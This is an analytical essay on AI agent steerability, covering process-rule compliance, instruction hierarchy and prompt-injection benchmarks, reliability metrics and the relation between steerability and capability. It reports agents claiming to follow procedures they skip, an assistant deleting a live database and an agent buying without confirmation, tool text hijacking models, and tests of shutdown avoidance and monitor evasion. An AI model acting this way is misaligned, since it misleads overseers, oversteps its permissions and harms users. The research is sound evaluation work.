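A robot may respond to every change of instruction and still not reach its goal. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes a different shortcut, in which the instruction triggers a familiar movement instead of guiding the robot to the named object. Told to pick up the butter, such a robot reaches for the place where the butter was in training. It would pass an instruction-swap test as long as every object stayed in its usual place. Increasing the instruction's influence could strengthen this habit, so the paper's method tries to amplify the part of the response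 that depends on where the object is and suppress the part that comes directly from the words. A test that detects both shortcuts has to vary the instruction and the objects' positions one at a time.

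## Agents on long tasks: following instructions about how the work is done

An agent that works on a computer can disobey instructions less visibly than a robot that picks up the wrong object. Such an agent is a language model that works through many steps by calling tools, which are programs that read files, search the web or change records. People often tell it how to work as well as what to produce. They may ask it to open each file separately, leave other folders alone, or get approval before it pays for anything. An agent can ignore these process instructions and still reach the goal, and the finished work may look the same as if it had followed them.

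*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two real cases. An assistant from Replit, a coding platform, deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The deletion was obvious afterwards, but the purchase could have passed a test that checked only whether the order went through.

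### Reading fifty files one at a time

In May 2026, Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested whether agents follow process instructions. In the main task, an agent has to check 50 files. It has one tool that opens a single file and another that handles many files in one call, and the process instruction is to read each file individually. Shin compares what the agent says it will do with the log of its tool calls:

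compliance gap = share of sessions in which the agent says it will follow the procedure − share in which the log shows that it did

With the default prompt, none of the six models read the files individually in any of the 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions but never followed it. Other versions of the prompt gave very different results. The table shows the average percentage of files that each model read individually.

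| Model | Default | "Do NOT batch read" | "As a senior auditor" | "Deadline tomorrow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 100 | 31 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 93 | 60 | 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 62 | 48 |

Shin emphasises the zeros, but quotes the default prompt only as "check these files". If the rest of the prompt didn't ask for individual reading, models that read the files in a batch broke no instruction, and the zeros only show a habit. The prompt that forbids batch reading is a clearer test. Given that prompt, four of the six models read at least 90% of the files individually, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 mostly ignored the ban. The deadline results are strange, since a deadline is no reason to work more slowly. Either the prompts differed in other ways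 or the models' choice of method depended heavily on minor details of wording.

Most of the models could evidently do the work as asked. One correcting message fixed the behaviour in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it with the default prompt. When Shin removed the batch tool, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini went from 0% to 100%. Llama 3.3 reached only 24%, so its failures may partly reflect trouble with a long series of steps.

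Compliance also varied widely between tasks. When asked to, agents recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time, but masked personal data before analysing it only 4% of the time. The masking task had no batch tool, so a tempting shortcut can't explain the low rate. Shin attributes the difference to developers training models on people's preferences between texts, because written reasons make a text look better, while masking leaves no trace that a rater would reward. This is plausible, but the tasks also differ in other ways, including how many steps they need. Developers also train agents to complete tasks, which would leave the same weakness if they reward only the result.

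Shin then asked people to judge compliance from the agents' text alone. In 15 of the sessions, the agent had followed the procedure, and the majority of nine raters recognised none of them. There were only three categories, so guessing would probably have got a few right. The raters seem to have shared a mistaken idea of what compliance looks like. Shin also offers a proof that no reader of the text, human or machine, can reliably detect the gap. But the proof assumes that whatever behaviour the text doesn't predict on average is statistically independent of the text, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The practical advice doesn't depend on the proof, since a program can count file reads in a log.

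These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages say little about current agents.

### The same goal, different obedience

*A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, June 2026) studies skills, which are folders of written guidance that an agent can open while it works. A skill might contain a company's preferred commands, naming rules and order of steps. The researchers generated about 1,000 tasks from 500 published skills, keeping the skills' rules out of the task descriptions. They ran 19 combinations of model and agent software on each task, with and without the skill.

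An LLM judge scored each result against two hidden lists, one for goal completion and one for instruction following, each worth 100 points. In one task, the agent had to repair a script that used outdated commands. One goal-completion item was whether the new script downloaded the right model to the right folder. One instruction-following item was whether the script checked the user's identity with the exact command the skill prescribes.

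With the skill available, 14 of the 19 combinations scored between 92.0 and 97.5 for goal completion, but between 60.1 and 88.0 for instruction following. Four models, including Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax 2.7, scored roughly 20 to 30 points below the strongest in instruction following.

An agent can earn instruction-following points simply because its usual way of working happens to match the skill. Its score without the skill measures how often this happens. The last column below therefore gives the points each agent gained from the skill as a share of the points it missed without it. Opus 4.8, for example, gained 28.2 of a possible 40.2 points.

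| Model | Goal completion with skill | Instruction following without skill | With skill | Share of missing points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.5 | 59.8 | 88.0 | 70% |
| GLM 5.1 | 97.2 | 51.2 | 85.0 | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 93.4 | 40.8 | 70.4 | 50% |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 89.2 | 40.1 | 59.0 | 32% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.0 | 48.7 | 60.1 | 22% |

Part of the contrast between the two scores comes from easy tasks. Shaposhnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't produce goals hard enough to separate the best models, and harder goals might spread those scores out too. But easy goals can't explain why Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 nano changed places. Kimi was ahead on both lists without the skill, but GPT-5.4 nano was ten points ahead in instruction following with it, so Kimi made less use of the guidance despite being the more competent model.

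Kimi may often not have opened the skill. Every other model run in the same agent software, Claude Code, took in at least 24% more text when the skill was available, while Kimi took in slightly less. MiniMax took in more text but still gained little, so it seems more likely to have read the rules without applying them. Both are failures of steering for the person who wrote the skill, but they need different remedies.

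Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only judge, which may have helped the other Claude models. Tessl, the company behind the study, also runs the registry that supplied the skills, so it has an interest in showing that skills work, but no obvious reason to favour one model.

An earlier benchmark, *AGENTIF* (2025), used 707 instructions, each with about 12 constraints, from 50 real applications. The best model followed fewer than 30% of the instructions perfectly. The 2026 scores don't show how far agents have improved since then, because *AGENTIF* required every constraint to hold, while the skills study gave partial credit.

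### Succeeding every time

Someone who gives an agent the same kind of job every day also needs it to succeed repeatedly. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent run, the chance that it succeeds on all k runs is p^k. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time therefore has about a 43% chance of completing eight runs without a failure (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43).

Researchers write this measure as pass^k. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For the same agent, pass@8 is 99.999999%.

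τ-bench, a family of benchmarks that began in 2024, made pass^k a common measure for agents. The agent plays a customer-service worker with a written policy and tools that change a database, and a second model plays the customer. The agent passes if the database ends up in the correct state. In March 2026, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, added banking tasks in which the agent has to find the relevant rules among about 700 documents. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a page from the company that maintains the benchmark, gives later results.

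In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built a similar benchmark, Thinkingbox-Bench, with 507 business tasks, and ran each task 20 times per model. The table shows these results alongside an early τ-bench result that *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports for GPT-4o. The last column shows p^k, which would be the result if every task had the same chance of success.

| Tasks and model | One run (%) | Every run (%) | Number of runs | p^k (%) |
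|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, GPT-4o | 61 | 25 | 8 | 1.9 |
| τ-bench banking, GPT-5.2 | 25.5 | 9.3 | 4 | 0.4 |
| τ-bench banking, GPT-5.5 | 37.4 | 20.6 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Thinkingbox-Bench, Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 17.6 | 20 | under 0.01 |
| Thinkingbox-Bench, Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 47.5 | 20 | 0.03 |

As with constraint scores, raising the average to a power gives far too low an estimate of the share of tasks passed on all 20 runs, here because tasks differ in difficulty. Claude Opus 5 passed nearly half of the tasks on every run, and these account for 71% of its successes. It succeeded in 36% of attempts at the remaining tasks. For Kimi-K3, the tasks it always passed account for only 31% of its successes. The two models are nine points apart on a single run but 30 points apart on the share of tasks passed on all 20, so the single-run score greatly understates the difference in how far an employer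 could depend on them.

The formula holds for each task separately if its chance of success is fixed and the runs are independent. But failures can also recur for a lasting reason. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 and pass@3 were equal on one group of tasks, so the model got each of those tasks entirely right in either all three attempts or none.

Qwen3.8-27B passed 89.4% of the Thinkingbox tasks at least once in 20 runs but only 10.9% in all 20. The difference between these figures may overstate how many failures were due to poor steerability rather than a lack of capability. As with best-of-N sampling, someone has to recognise the successful run, and an agent that has already refunded the wrong customer can't simply try again. Some of the variation may also come from the simulated customer, whose replies can differ between runs.

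Agents can fail these tests for reasons other than not following instructions. When the banking tests first came out, even agents that were given the relevant documents directly passed only about 40% of the tasks, so many failures involved difficulty applying complicated rules. Single-run scores have since risen, and Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking* page lists Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%.

As with rewording tests, an agent can get a perfect consistency score while disobeying instructions. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent scores 0 on a task if it succeeds half the time, 0.64 if it succeeds either 90% or 10% of the time, and 1 if it always fails. The pass^k metric gives credit only for successes, but it detects a broken rule only if the check for success includes that rule.

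### Whose instruction should win

Agents often receive instructions from several sources. A developer, such as a bank, writes a system prompt, and a customer types a request. The documents and web pages that the agent opens may also contain instructions. Usually, the developer's instructions take priority over the user's, and text that a tool returns has no authority.

Suppose a bank tells its agent to approve refunds of up to $100 and to pass anything larger to an employee. A customer asks for $500 and tells the agent to ignore the limit. An agent that gives every instruction equal weight, or obeys whichever came last, may pay it. That agent would look perfectly steerable in a benchmark of single requests, but the bank can't steer it because any customer can override the bank's rules. Anyone reporting a steerability score for an agent therefore has to specify whose targets were used and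 what other people were asking for at the time.

An agent should also follow user requests that the developer's rules allow. If a bank lets customers choose their language, an agent that answers a French request in English fails both the bank and the customer. A good test includes such requests to check that users still control whatever the developer hasn't restricted.

IHEval, a 2025 benchmark, tests both instructions that agree and instructions that conflict, across system messages, user messages, earlier conversation and tool outputs. *Control Illusion* (Geng and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models respect the priority of the system message or favour certain kinds of constraint. Suppose the system message asks for French and the user asks for English. If the model answers in French, it may have obeyed the system message, or it may have chosen French anyway. Swapping the two instructions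 distinguishes these explanations. Shin reports that Geng and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed the higher-priority instruction 20.3% of the time and GPT-4o 47.0%.

Models still differ in whether they follow the system message or the user when the two conflict. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts over format, wording and style. Some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and others were unaffected by which message an instruction was in. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user. When the researchers edited its activations, its compliance with the system message rose from 13% to 53%, so it was able to follow the system message more often than it normally did. They tried this on only four conflicts.

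Newer models score much higher on direct conflicts between instructions. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations for HiddenLayer, a security company. In one part, the user tries to get the model to break a rule set in the system prompt. In the other, the user sets an ordinary task and a tool returns text containing an unauthorised instruction. The figures show how often models kept to the higher-priority requirement.

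| Model | Developer against user (%) | User against tool text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

When nothing conflicted with the developer's rules, the average was 96.6%, so most of the failures when users contradicted those rules came from the conflict rather than inability. However, the rise since 2025 is partly due to a different test. A prohibition in a system prompt is a clearer sign that the developer cares about the rule than a request for French. A model can also pass a prohibition test by refusing, which helps cautious models.

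Rules about method were among the hardest to enforce. Models obeyed a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. Clearer instructions helped with rules in general. On a shared set of direct conflicts, average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. Developers can therefore prevent much of the noncompliance with better wording, but they first have to discover that models don't reliably follow the plain rule.

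Grok 4.20's two scores show that a model that resists users' instructions may still follow instructions in text from tools. Across all the models, instructions in tool text to change the format or language of the answer succeeded about half the time, but attempts to extract protected information succeeded only about a fifth of the time. Models seem to respond more to whether an instruction looks dangerous than to whether its source has the authority to give it.

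LLM judges can get the priority wrong too. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) asked judges to choose between pairs of answers, including some to prompts with conflicting instructions drawn from IHEval. On those, most judges did significantly worse than guessing, because they tended to prefer the answer that obeyed the user and broke the system prompt's rule. Using such a judge to supply rewards would train a model to obey the user over the system prompt. McCauley and colleagues graded with programs where they could and gave their LLM judges detailed rubrics. The judges' verdicts matched human labels on all 300 answers the team checked.

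### When checking the result is enough

One could object that following instructions about method mostly doesn't matter if the work comes out right. An agent that checks 50 files in one call and finds every error has saved its user time. People often prescribe a method because it is the one they know, and an agent may find a better one. Li and colleagues excluded tasks whose checks depended on the sequence of tool calls, so that agents could get credit for any valid approach.

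Outcome tests can also catch an agent that does more than it was asked, as long as they cover everything the agent could have changed. Sierra reports that many models do what the customer asked and then take an extra action, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only wanted a replacement card. A test that compares the whole database with the correct final state will fail such a run.

Checking the final result doesn't always show whether an agent followed a rule about method. If an agent analyses medical records without masking the names first, its report may be identical to one written with the names masked, but the names have already reached a system that shouldn't have had them. Similarly, if an agent makes a payment without asking a customer who would have approved it, the record is the same as if it had asked. People also often specify a method because they can't check the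 result. For example, an auditor may tell an agent to read every file because the auditor doesn't know which ones contain errors, and so couldn't tell from the agent's findings whether it had missed any.

How serious a broken rule is also depends on whether a person is supervising the agent. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working unattended. Because human review only helps if the reviewer can see the violation, they had a language model check the full record of each τ-bench session for broken rules, including unauthorised changes and skipped identity checks. The newest models broke markedly fewer rules than older ones, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

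Outcome tests are probably enough for work that someone can check completely and undo easily, such as a draft or a change to well-tested code, and enforcing a method there may only slow the agent down. They aren't enough for work that involves private data, payments or audits. Evaluating that work requires a log of what the agent did and instructions specific enough to check against it, such as "read each file individually" rather than "be thorough".

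## Comparing models: does steerability rise with capability?

Following instructions takes skill, so one could object that steerability is just another capability, like mathematics or translation, and that better models will have more of it. Some evaluators have treated it that way. Until June 2026, Artificial Analysis included IFBench in its Intelligence Index, a combined score for general ability.

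Whether the objection succeeds depends on what it would mean for the two to be separate.

### Three senses of "separate"

Height and weight are separate by definition, because one is a length and the other a mass. They are still correlated, since tall people tend to be heavier. But one can change without the other, as when an adult diets and gets lighter without getting shorter.

Capability and steerability are also separate by definition, because a model may be able to do something without reliably doing it when asked. No experiment could disprove that distinction, but the distinction doesn't show that measuring both is worthwhile.

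Across existing models, steerability and capability are statistically separate unless a model's capability score predicts its steerability score as accurately as repeating the steerability test would.

They are separately changeable if training can raise one score while the other stays put or falls.

Two quantities can be strongly correlated even when each can be changed without the other. If everyone ate the same food, height might predict weight almost perfectly, but a change of diet would still change weight alone. Similarly, if every developer put more effort into instruction tuning whenever it built a larger model, steerability and capability scores would rise together across models, even though training could still change either one alone.

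### Qwen3 at two sizes

The simplest way to isolate the effect of size is to compare large and small models from the same family. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (January 2026) did this with Qwen3 models of 4 and 30 billion parameters. Each size came in three versions: a base model, an instruct model tuned to follow requests, and a thinking model trained to reason at length before answering.

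The test has 76 scenarios that tempt a model to do things that would help with almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown, evading monitoring or copying itself. A short instruction at the end of each prompt either encouraged or forbade this behaviour. GPT-5.2 then judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed it. The gap between the rates of such answers under the two instructions measures how far a short instruction can change a model's answers.

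| Qwen3 version | Rate when encouraged (%) | Rate when forbidden (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 65.91 | 23.53 | 42.38 |
| 30B base | 60.00 | 25.35 | 34.65 |
| 4B instruct | 71.83 | 4.23 | 67.60 |
| 30B instruct | 81.69 | 2.82 | 78.87 |
| 4B thinking | 81.69 | 9.86 | 71.83 |
| 30B thinking | 73.24 | 4.23 | 69.01 |

Size had no consistent effect. The larger model had a smaller gap in the base and thinking versions but a larger one in the instruct version, and the average gap over the three versions was 60.6 points at 4 billion parameters and 60.8 at 30 billion. Post-training had a much larger effect. The base and instruct versions differed by 25 points for the small model and 44 for the large one. Instruction tuning may therefore have a larger effect on a more capable base model, although this is only one pair of models.

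The paper also reports that the larger tuned models showed the behaviour less often when the instruction forbade it. For the instruct models, the percentages correspond to 3 and 2 answers out of 71, a difference of one answer. The base models' figures are even less reliable because the rates exclude unusable answers. The 4B base model's rate of 65.91% is possible only if it gave 44 usable answers, 29 of which showed the behaviour.

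Refusals also make the models harder to compare. When an instruction forbade the unwanted behaviour, the 30B instruct model refused 20% of the requests on safety grounds and the 4B version refused 6%. A refusal avoids the behaviour but leaves the task undone. The paper also ranks the models' capability only roughly, by size and type, so it can't show how steerability changes with measured capability.

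### Who is doing the steering

The same paper distinguishes two kinds of steerability. Authorized steerability is how reliably builders and legitimate users can get the behaviour they intend. Unauthorized steerability is how easily attackers can get behaviour the builders have disallowed. Builders want unauthorized steerability to be low and authorized steerability to be high, so that an order to stop works.

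Suppose the forbidding instruction comes from the builder and the encouraging one from an attacker. The gap in the table then combines how well the builder can control the model with how easily the attacker can misuse it. The 4B instruct model avoided the behaviour 95.8% of the time when the builder forbade it, and showed it 71.8% of the time when the attacker encouraged it. For the 30B model, the figures were 97.2% and 81.7%. The gap grew by 11.3 points, of which 9.9 came from the model becoming easier to misuse and only 1.4 from it becoming easier to control. Under a single steerability score, all 11.3 points would count as an improvement.

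The experiment never put the two instructions in the same prompt, so it doesn't show whether a model would still follow the builder's rule if an attacker contradicted it. Tests of conflicting instructions, such as IH-Benchmark, measure that directly.

Open-weight models make the problem worse, because anyone can retrain them to stop refusing. A developer that keeps the parameters on its own servers can prevent this and watch for misuse, though it can't stop every hostile prompt. One proposed remedy for open-weight models is unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from the parameters. If it works, it lowers unauthorized steerability by lowering capability, since an attacker can't extract knowledge the model no longer has.

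### When training for reasoning weakens obedience

Training on hard problems gives a sharper test of whether capability and steerability can change separately. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called MathIF to see how such training affects obedience. It has 420 mathematics problems, from primary school exercises to competition questions. Each has one to three constraints that a program can check, such as using no commas, answering in Chinese or ending with a set phrase. The best of the 23 reasoning models they tested, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on 50.7% of the problems.

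They then trained four small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, using worked solutions from a stronger model, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, or both. The results for the 7-billion-parameter general model are below. The mathematics column averages scores from separate benchmarks.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | All constraints met (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95 | 13.59 |
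| Worked solutions | 7.86 | 23.10 |
| Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning | 7.62 | 32.82 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.48 | 28.39 |
| Reinforcement learning with a small format reward | 14.52 | 24.80 |

Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score more than doubled after training, while its obedience score halved, a drop well beyond chance. Across all four starting models and four kinds of training, mathematics scores rose in 15 of 16 cases and obedience scores fell in 15 of 16. Most of the falls in obedience were only one or two points, about the size of the sampling error, because the other three models met all their constraints on no more than 10% of problems before training.

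These results show that training can move the two scores in opposite directions, but not that it must. None of these runs rewarded the model for meeting the constraints. A bonus of 0.1 for marking off the reasoning from the answer preserved most of Qwen2.5-7B's ability to follow constraints, although this formatting wasn't one of them. The bonus also reduced the gain in mathematics. The last stage of Tülu 3's training rewarded both correct mathematics and satisfied constraints, and it raised both scores.

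Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning is part of the cause, because it puts thousands of words between the instruction and the answer. They found that models followed instructions less often when they reasoned for longer. That could be because harder problems need more reasoning, so they also varied the length directly. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model further reinforcement learning with different limits on response length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the model met all constraints on 19.1% of problems and scored 28.7% in mathematics. With about 8,000, the figures were 14.3% and 39.8%. The share of problems on which it met all constraints didn't fall steadily between those limits, so the trend is weaker than these two results suggest.

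A reminder recovered much of the lost instruction-following in a larger model, Qwen3-32B. When the researchers repeated the constraints at the end of its reasoning, the share of problems on which it met them all rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while the share it solved correctly fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model was evidently able to meet many of the constraints it had broken, so those failures show a lack of steerability.

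### Instructions about the reasoning itself

In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow instructions about the reasoning they write before an answer. They paired 300 questions in mathematics and science with six kinds of rule, such as using a particular language, writing only in capitals or staying under a word limit. They applied the rule to the reasoning in one condition and to an explanation in the final response in the other, keeping the questions and rules otherwise the same.

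On average, the six open-weight models followed the rule 57.3% of the time in the response and 15.6% of the time in the reasoning. Qwen3-235B had the highest rate in the response, 78.7%, but followed the rule only 25.0% of the time in its reasoning. No model reasoned entirely in capitals or in JSON when asked to, although the models followed those rules much more often in the response. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language.

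The models could follow the same rules elsewhere, so a lack of basic skill explains little of the difference. The more likely cause is that training rewards a correct final answer regardless of the form of the reasoning that leads to it. Reasoning in an awkward format may also be harder than presenting finished work in one.

Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on only 238 examples of reasoning that obeyed the rules. Compliance in the reasoning rose from 11% to 27%, and accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. After another 715 examples, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%. Steerability rose while competence fell, the reverse of what happened in MathIF's training runs. Kwon and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to overfitting on training examples that differed from the test questions, so better data might prevent the loss.

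The same study found a reason for steerability and capability to rise together. Each model followed rules about its reasoning more often on the question sets that were easier for it, with an average correlation of 0.78, though each correlation is based on only five sets. In MathIF, too, models met constraints most often on the primary school problems. If this holds in general, a more capable model will seem more steerable on a fixed test because the test is easier for it. People who give the more capable model harder work may see no improvement in steerability.

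### Why reasoning helped in ComplexIF

In ComplexIF, Qwen3.5 27B completed many more tasks with reasoning switched on. This seems to contradict MathIF, but the two studies changed different things. Most of MathIF's evidence concerns the effects of training a model to reason about mathematics. ComplexIF compared one finished model with and without reasoning, so the model's parameters, including any effects of instruction tuning, stayed the same.

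The models also used their reasoning for different things. In MathIF, most of it goes to solving the problem, and the model can lose track of the constraint. In ComplexIF, the constraints are most of the difficulty, so the model can use its reasoning to meet them. For example, if each sentence must begin with the last word of the previous one, the model can draft the sentences and check them. The reminder experiment fits this explanation, because it made the model return to the constraints just after it had finished a long calculation.

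In the Qwen3 comparison, the thinking model had a larger gap than the instruct model at 4 billion parameters and a smaller one at 30 billion, so the comparison doesn't settle whether reasoning makes a model easier to steer. The effect probably depends on what the model's training rewarded and on whether the model applies its reasoning to the instruction.

### Looking for hidden factors

To find out whether capability and steerability are separate statistically, researchers need scores from many models on many tests. Factor analysis, a method psychologists developed for studying human intelligence, looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why some scores rise and fall together. The basic model is:

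x = Lf + e

Here x lists a model's test scores, f lists its factors, and e is the error specific to each test. L is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor.

Suppose general ability were the only thing a group of tests had in common. With standardized scores, the correlation between any two tests would then be the product of their loadings on general ability. Two instruction-following tests with loadings of 0.7 would have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If their actual correlation is 0.80, they share something besides general ability. It might be steerability, or it might only be that both tests count words.

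Kearns (2025) explains in a master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, how to tell whether a group of tests measures something distinct. The tests should correlate with one another, and more strongly than they do with tests of other things. For steerability, that would mean that models' scores on following word limits, personas and rules about method correlate with one another, and more strongly than any of them does with scores on mathematics.

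*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), the earliest study of this kind for language models, analysed 29 models, including GPT-3 and InstructGPT, on 27 tasks. None of the tasks measured how well a model follows constraints, so the analysis could not have found a steerability factor. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors, labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, accounted for 82% of the variation. With so few models, the analysis also fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

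It did find that instruction-tuned models tended to score higher in reasoning (a correlation of +0.44) and lower in language modelling (−0.50), which is predicting the next word of ordinary text. But only eight of the models were instruction-tuned, and five of those were versions of InstructGPT. The three smaller InstructGPT models reasoned about as well as the GPT-3 models of the same size and were much worse at predicting text. The two largest reasoned far better than the largest GPT-3 and were slightly better at predicting text. The two correlations therefore come from different models, and neither is a general effect of tuning.

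### Factor or size?

When researchers apply factor analysis to language models' test scores, one factor often accounts for most of the variation. Kearns argues that this factor is largely a stand-in for model size. Larger models do better on almost every test, so a method that extracts what the tests have in common will pick up size first, and researchers may label it general ability.

Height and vocabulary would show a similar pattern among schoolchildren. Both increase with age, so a factor analysis of children aged 5 to 15 would find them correlated, even though growing taller doesn't teach anyone words. The correlation would be much weaker among children of the same age.

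The figures Kearns cites are consistent with model size playing a large part, but other factors may matter too. In a study of 591 open models, a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, but parameter count explained only 25% of the variation in that factor. In Burnell and colleagues' data, size explained about half of the variation in comprehension. These figures probably understate the effect of scale, because models also differ in how much text they train on.

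In Kearns's own method, a model's size influences its abilities, which in turn influence its scores, with an allowance for error. When fitted to results from a public leaderboard of open models, the method removed the dominant factor and predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than an existing method based on scaling laws. Nobody can apply it directly to the leading commercial models, because companies such as OpenAI don't disclose how many parameters their models have.

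Even if instruction-following scores correlate strongly with capability scores across models, the two may measure different things. Both may rise because developers with more money build larger models and tune them more carefully.

### What capability leaves unexplained

A simpler method works with only two scores per model. Researchers draw the line that best predicts steerability from capability, then measure each model's residual, which is its distance above or below that line. The table shows five invented models.

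| Model | Capability | Steerability | Predicted steerability | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 39 | 42 | −3 |
| B | 40 | 62 | 54 | +8 |
| C | 50 | 62 | 60 | +2 |
| D | 60 | 56 | 66 | −10 |
| E | 80 | 81 | 78 | +3 |

Average capability is 50 and average steerability is 60. To get the slope of the line, multiply each model's distance from the average capability by its distance from the average steerability, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the squared capability distances. That gives 1,200/2,000 = 0.6, so:

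predicted steerability = 60 + 0.6 × (capability − 50)

Measuring steerability is useful even though its correlation with capability is 0.89. Someone who chose D over B for its higher capability would get a model that is harder to direct, because D is 10 points below the line and B is 8 points above it.

A residual reflects chance and any capability that the capability test missed, as well as steerability. If D's low score reflects the model itself, D should also fall below the line on a different steerability test. If it doesn't, the residual was probably noise or a quirk of the first test.

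A ceiling on steerability scores can distort the residuals. Suppose an easier test gives every model 25 more points, up to a maximum of 85. B, C and E all reach 85, A gets 64 and D gets 81. The models haven't changed, but with a new line fitted to these scores, D's residual shrinks from −10 to −2, which nearly hides its problem. E's residual changes from +3 to −4, so the most steerable model now looks slightly hard to steer for its capability.

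Missing results can distort the correlation just as much. If D's developer withholds the model's disappointing steerability score, the correlation rises from 0.89 across all five models to 0.97 across the remaining four. Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, so even a complete list of public models is not a fair sample of the ones developers have built.

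MathIF provides real scores for this method, because Fu and colleagues also had every model solve the problems without constraints. Across the 23 models, the correlation between solving the problems and meeting all the constraints is 0.77. So models that were better at mathematics generally met the constraints more often, even though training the same model to be better at mathematics usually made it meet them less often. The strongest models tend to be large ones or members of the Qwen3 family, whose developers evidently did more than train them on mathematics.

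The best-fitting line leaves about 40% of the variation in obedience unexplained. All six Qwen3 models are on or above the line, by up to 17 points, and both Open-Reasoner-Zero models are below it, by 8 and 17. Because models in the same family fall on the same side, the differences probably come from training rather than chance. They may still reflect practice with particular kinds of constraint, since MathIF took many of its constraint types from earlier benchmarks.

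Some models in the comparison are also about equally capable but differ in how reliably people can direct them. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B solved 65.5% of the problems and met all the constraints on 15.5%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, with less than half as many parameters, solved 67.1% and met all the constraints on 39.3%. Sampling error is only two or three points, too small to explain the difference in how often they met the constraints. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published an equivalent comparison for the leading models of late 2026.

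### What the leaderboards show

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page put Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%. MiniMax-M3 and the earlier Grok 4.20 were next with 82.9% each. With 294 prompts, sampling error is about two points, so these three are effectively tied.

Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on its Intelligence Index that month, but neither is among the three leaders named on the IFBench page. They may have scored lower, or the company may not have tested them. When it dropped IFBench from the index in June, it promised to keep testing new models on it, but its *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists no results for instruction following. The two models' absence from the IFBench leaders is therefore not evidence that they are hard to steer.

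Claude Fable 5, an older model, has both scores. It led the index in June 2026 with 60, while MiniMax-M3 scored 44 on the same version. On IFBench, Fable 5 scored 63.5%, according to Dataconomy's *Claude Fable 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Opus 4.8 Fallback)* (2026), which republishes Artificial Analysis's data. That is 19 points below MiniMax-M3, a reversal far too large to be sampling error. The Dataconomy page misprints some other scores, including one as 926%, so the 63.5% figure needs some caution.

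Even if the figure is correct, it doesn't show that MiniMax-M3 is easier to direct in general. Yoon and colleagues found that the models that satisfied IFBench's constraints most often also lost the most answer quality. A high score also doesn't carry over to every kind of instruction. In IH-Benchmark, for example, Grok 4.20 was worse than average at ignoring unauthorised instructions in tool text.

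Artificial Analysis said it removed IFBench "due to saturation", because the test no longer separated the leading models well enough. *Saturation* usually means that the best models all score close to the maximum. The three leaders on IFBench are tied, but the most capable model of the time scored 19 points lower, which doesn't fit that description.

The removal does solve one statistical problem. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* lists IFBench among the ten tests in version 4.0 of the index, so comparing IFBench scores with that version meant partly comparing IFBench with itself. This overlap would have made steerability and capability look more alike than they were.

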